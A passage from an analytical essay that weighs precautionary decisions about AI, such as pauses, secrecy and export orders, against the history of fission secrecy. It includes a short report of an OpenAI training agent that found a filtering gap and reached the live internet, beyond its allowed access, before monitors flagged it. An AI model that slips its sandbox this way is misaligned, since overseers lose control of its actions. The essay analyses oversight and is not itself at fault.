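The laboratory trial with novices moves an estimate much less, because it was so small for such difficult tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the actual rates were around 6%. At those rates, Hong and colleagues calculate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. It would have missed one 64% of the time. If AI made no difference at all, the trial would have found nothing about 95% of the time. Finding nothing therefore favours "no effect" over "doubled odds" by a factor of only

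0.95 / 0.64 ≈ 1.5.

Someone who thought a doubling of the odds and no effect were equally likely before the trial should now give the doubling about a 40% chance. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so a non-significant result was 3.5 times as likely with no effect as with a tripling. Someone who thought those two equally likely should now give the tripling a 22% chance. These figures use only the fact that the main result was not significant. The pooled estimate of 1.4 suggests that some benefit is still more likely than none.

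Each of the other tests also raises or lowers the estimate, but their effects can't simply be added up. Two written tests that share a weakness, such as rewarding textbook knowledge, provide little more evidence than one.

The closest match in the history of fission is perhaps the argument over whether a bomb was feasible, which also depended on rough estimates and took years to resolve. Uranium's properties stayed the same after Frisch and Peierls found roughly the right way to answer that question. But AI models keep changing, so a test from the summer of 2025 is already a poor guide to what a novice could do with a model from the end of 2026.

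A better trial is possible, but it would need about 315 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, assuming that 6.6% of people succeed without AI. That is about four times as many participants as the 2025 trial had. To be of much use, the trial would also have to finish before the models it tested were out of date.

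## Acting before the answer is known

A trial large enough to show whether AI helps novices make a virus would take months, and companies and governments have to decide before it finished. Physicists at Columbia University were in a similar position at the end of January 1939. They knew that uranium nuclei split, but not whether splitting released neutrons.

Szilard asked a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to tell Fermi that fission was likely to release neutrons, that they might lead to bombs, and that physicists should keep the matter to themselves. Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!", and he and Szilard went to Fermi's office to ask what he meant. Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility. When Rabi asked how remote, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". He said he would get excited if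 he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him that chance of dying.

Szilard told this story many years later, so the wording may not be exact. He thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but for Fermi that meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while for Szilard it meant acting as though one would happen and taking "all the necessary precautions" (quoted by Weart).

Fermi was following a sensible rule about what to believe, since most exciting ideas in physics are wrong, while Szilard was deciding what to prepare for. A person can think a chain reaction probably won't work and still take precautions in case it does.

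### Weighing a small chance

A simple rule for such decisions is to act if

p × e × L > C.

Here p is the probability that the technology has crossed the threshold, and L is the loss that would follow. The measure would prevent a share e of that loss and costs C whether or not the danger is real.

Suppose that the loss would be 1,000 units, and that a measure costing 10 would prevent 30% of it. If p is 2%, the expected benefit is

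0.02 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 6,

and the measure isn't worth its cost. At 5% the benefit is 15, and it is. The dividing line is 10/300, or about 3.3%.

Fermi's 10% is three times that, but it was his estimate for a chain reaction, and a bomb required more. If he had put the chance that a chain reaction would lead to a bomb at one in three, p would have been 3.3%, which is the threshold. He also doubted that secrecy would work. With p at 10% but e at only 5%, the benefit drops to 5. Szilard and Fermi could therefore have agreed about the physics and still disagreed about what to do.

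The rule is easy to abuse, because a large enough L can justify almost anything. If the loss is a million units, the measure passes at any p above one in 30,000, and nobody can estimate such a small probability for a new technology. Someone who argues from a very large L should have some evidence for p besides the severity of the outcome.

### Experiments and irreversible losses

The rule compares acting now with doing nothing, but people can often wait for a measurement instead. Suppose a cheap experiment will soon show for certain whether the danger is real, and the measure will work just as well afterwards. Someone who waits pays the cost C only if the danger is real, so the expected gain is p × (e × L − C).

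| p | Net gain from acting now | Net gain from waiting for the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −4 | 5.8 |
| 5% | 5 | 14.5 |
| 10% | 20 | 29 |

Waiting for the experiment is better in every row, and at 2% it makes the measure worth taking when it otherwise wouldn't be. But a measure taken later often prevents less of the loss. At 5%, waiting is better only if the measure would still prevent at least 11% of the loss after the experiment.

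Fission was a good case for waiting, because one afternoon's experiment was decisive. AI is a worse case, since it has no such test.

Multiplying a probability by a loss makes most sense for someone who faces many similar decisions, because good and bad luck average out, and less sense when a single loss would end everything. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, who was working on the American bomb, noticed that its heat might start a fusion reaction in the air or the sea and set the world on fire. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled thinking it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take that chance. Further calculations convinced Teller and his colleagues that it could not happen.

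They were right, but Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, is not satisfied with how they checked. The work was secret, so nobody outside the project reviewed it, and the people doing the calculations wanted the bomb. In 1954 scientists at Los Alamos predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 5 megatons. It yielded three times that, because they had assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. Ord suggests having one team argue against the bomb and another repeat the analysis independently. Both steps would have been a small burden compared with the loss they guarded against.

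Some choices are also easier to undo than others. A physicist can publish a withheld paper later, but cannot take back a result that foreign governments have already read. When two options look about equally good, this is a reason to prefer the more reversible one.

### The price of a false alarm

Someone who acts whenever p reaches 5%, and who estimates p correctly, will be acting against an imaginary danger 19 times out of 20. The chance that five such alarms in a row all turn out to be false is

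0.95⁵ ≈ 77%.

People who see only the outcomes may stop listening, even though every decision was sound. If each false alarm does T units of harm by reducing trust, the measure in the 5% example is worthwhile only if 15 is more than 10 + 0.95 × T, so T has to be below about 5.3.

Trust is harder to keep when a company warns about its own product. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said of Anthropic's proposal for a global brake on AI development, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down" (*Scientific American*, "Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced"). He thought the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed.

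A warning does less damage to trust if its author states a probability and says in advance what evidence would lead them to withdraw it. A year without a disaster is consistent with a 5% chance of one, so someone who gave that estimate loses less credibility than someone who said disaster was coming.

### The attempt to keep fission secret

In the mid-1930s, years before he had a result to hide, Szilard suggested that physicists share dangerous findings only with laboratories in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to Weart, he expected many people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

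On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that neutrons from fission might make bombs possible. He added that physicists in New York were considering holding back publication, and that he would cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Joliot-Curie got a letter from Fermi that did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so the French team assumed the Americans had dropped the idea, and in March they published their discovery of the neutrons.

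The Columbia physicists sent off their own papers on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later, Szilard and Teller pressed Fermi to hold them back. Fermi disliked secrecy on principle, but he said that this was a democracy and accepted the majority's view. Then they heard about the French paper, and Fermi decided there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He argued that if the Americans kept quiet, they would know Joliot-Curie's results but he would not know theirs, so he would have to agree to secrecy too. They left the decision to their dean, George Pegram.

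While Pegram thought about it, Szilard's friends looked for allies. On 31 March the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a friend in the Paris team with a clever scheme. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Most of the people they approached agreed:

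- In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised their support.
- Bohr doubted both that a bomb would work and that anyone could keep the secret, but he drafted a letter telling his institute in Copenhagen to publish nothing without asking him.
- A group in Washington that had also seen neutrons from uranium promised to hold back further papers.
- The editor of the *Physical Review*, John Tate, joined. Nearly every important American physics paper crossed his desk.

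The French refused around 5 April, cabling that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. They had misunderstood, since the Washington neutrons appeared some seconds after fission and were too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this, and Joliot-Curie answered that his opinion was "to publish now".

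He had several reasons. He believed in open science, and his team might lose the money to develop nuclear power if others published first. The team also expected the Germans and the Russians to get hold of privately circulated papers anyway. They could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to such an unusual pact, since as far as they knew only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind it. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American would have made the scheme more plausible to them.

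Their doubt about the other laboratories was reasonable, because a secret needs everyone's cooperation. If six groups are each 90% likely to comply, and they decide independently, the chance that all six do is

0.9⁶ ≈ 53%.

Pegram then allowed the Columbia papers to be published. By Szilard's account, he too relied on a mistake. Rabi had discovered that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew the results, and concluded that they had already spread, but Szilard had told Goldhaber in confidence. The French estimate of the number of neutrons appeared on 22 April, and governments began to act within days.

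### Censorship in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States continued. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors. He also proposed a fund to compensate young physicists, who had no reputation yet and would lose the most by not publishing. In April an admiral at a meeting of the US government's uranium committee suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

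Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep his measurement of graphite secret, but this time Pegram took Szilard's side. In May, Louis Turner agreed to delay his paper on the element later named plutonium. On 15 June, two Berkeley physicists published their discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium. They hadn't seen its connection with bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against the publication.

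Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who sat on a committee of the National Research Council, had by then found a way round the problem. He wrote to the editors of scientific journals and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks his group controlled what American journals published about fission, with no help from the government. While the German army was overrunning France, Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed this six months earlier.

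### Whether secrecy bought any time

Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. *MIRI's New report* summarizes her conclusions that Szilard kept many sensitive results out of print and that his efforts probably slowed the German project on average, across the ways events might have gone. But this may not have mattered much, because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

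Alex Wellerstein told Grace that the 1939 campaign had modest success but got physicists thinking about security and created their first serious system for reviewing papers. That system grew into the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. The people who set it up thought it would be temporary, but some of it became permanent.

Fermi's graphite measurement is the best candidate for a secret that made a difference. Publishing it would have shown German physicists that their own measurement was wrong, and might have saved them from depending on heavy water. But Ord points out that Soviet physicists published accurate measurements in a prominent journal and the Germans don't seem to have noticed. The Soviets in turn overlooked the neptunium paper for three years. Censorship also alerted the Soviets, who guessed in 1940 that America was working on a bomb when the names of well-known physicists disappeared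 from the journals.

Ord argues against relying on secrecy mainly because of spies. A summary of the British committee's report reached Moscow in September 1941, at about the time American scientists saw the report. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist on the British team, later passed on detailed plans for the plutonium bomb. Ord estimates that key ideas leaked between two months and two years after each breakthrough. If AI companies kept secrets no better, a developer would have almost no lead to use for safety work.

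He concedes that the Soviets may have been unusually good at spying. They were also allies of the countries they spied on, and many of their informants were convinced communists. Even so, they had to turn the ideas they stole into a weapon. Historians often estimate that spying saved them one or two years, but their first bomb still came four years after the American one. An AI company's lead could shrink much faster than the American lead did if thieves took a finished model, or more slowly if they took only ideas and lacked the chips to use them.

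Hatz reports another objection, from Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's own deliberation and the trust that cooperation requires. This seems more serious for a permanent system than for Szilard's first proposal, which would have delayed printing but let friendly laboratories keep reading each other's work. His scheme would probably have prevented only a small share of the danger, but its drawbacks were also small, so it was worth trying.

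### When a warning starts a race

Frisch, Peierls and Einstein wanted action because they feared a German bomb. After the war Einstein said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing." Ord thinks the race was reasonable given what people knew at the time. Germany started an official programme early, and it could have afforded a bomb, since it spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. But Ord also notes that signs of the American work slightly sped up the German programme, and that the Americans' results helped the Soviets.

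To allow for this, the rule needs another term. If acting raises the chance of the same loss by an amount a, the measure is worthwhile only if

p × e × L > C + a × L.

In the 5% example, the net benefit is 5 units. An increase of half a percentage point in the chance of catastrophe would cancel it.

The case for racing depended heavily on how far the Germans had got. The American and British governments seem to have done very little spying on the German programme until after the Normandy landings of June 1944, which Ord finds puzzling. Learning more about a rival before joining a race against it is often very valuable.

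Competition also discourages AI companies from slowing down. *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, a statement signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of setting the pace, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *Axios' AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown (2026)* compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by going ahead whatever the others do. In the article, Leo Gao of OpenAI, one of the signatories, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

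According to a report summarised by Fudan University, a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind its competitors without making the world much safer. This is a good argument against a long pause by one company, but a weaker one against a short pause, especially when the danger comes from that company's own model.

### The withdrawal of two models in June

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although a presidential order that June had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

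The case for the withdrawal is that a government can stop a company that would not stop by itself, and that losing a product for 19 days is a small, reversible harm. If the models made serious cyberattacks easier, even a few weeks would have given people time to fix some software.

The argument against the order is that it probably prevented little, because many attackers don't need the strongest model and the order didn't cover models that other companies already sold. It also took the two models away from defenders. Unless officials publish their criteria, outsiders can't tell how likely officials thought the danger was, or what had changed by 1 July. Companies then can't predict the next order, and the public can't learn from this one whether officials judge such risks well.

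### OpenAI's pause in September

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. In its safety case, the written argument that the work was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the internet. *IANS's OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models (2026)* reports that the company stopped the training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and all tool use by those models. The pause was to last until staff had confirmed the repair and tested the system against further attacks. It ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

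This decision had two strengths. OpenAI acted because a specific assumption had failed, so it could say what would have to be true before work resumed. The decision also caused little disruption. *北京商报's OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练 (2026)*, an article in a Beijing business newspaper, notes that ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept running.

The same article gives reasons to think the danger was modest. Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, human reviewers received it three minutes later, and OpenAI rated the incident as less severe than earlier ones. But it was the second such pause in three months, and the company said there could be more. Stopping only after something goes wrong gives no protection if the first failure is a disaster.

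Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had made a related criticism of earlier slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) that they were a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He also thought companies were still not using the extra time to add serious preventive controls. OpenAI's stated condition for resuming work partly answered his complaint about predictability, but outsiders had no way to verify it.

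### Anthropic's six-week delay

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he said that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend, and to protect its weights better, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

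Anthropic is delaying one training run. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model behind the figure slightly underestimates the delay. The effect is so small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

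Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Lifland thinks this could matter more. He estimates that if a company kept doing this while AI research sped up, it would postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and find that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days.

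Amodei calls a waiting period "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". The comparison is slightly off. Control rods absorb neutrons, which lowers the multiplication factor k, and enough rods stop the reaction. A waiting period makes each generation of models take longer but leaves each improvement as productive as before, so it can only slow the loop.

In his September essay, Amodei had argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Three days is less than 1% of a year. If delay were the only benefit, and preventing harm were simply proportional to the time gained, e would be about 0.008. With a loss of 1,000 and a cost of 10, the measure would then fail even if the danger were certain, because

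1 × 0.008 × 1,000 = 8.

Critics make much the same point without calculations. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says that Amodei is now offering to slow down to 85 when he ought to stop the car. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race by racing itself, though it also shows them better practices.

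The best defence of Anthropic's decision to delay the run is that its main purpose wasn't to postpone dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company's effort to raise its standards includes moving more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. A hundred people working for six weeks do more than eleven years of one person's work. They do it before the new model exists, when better security can still prevent its theft. Whether that justifies the delay depends on what they achieve, which outsiders can't yet judge.
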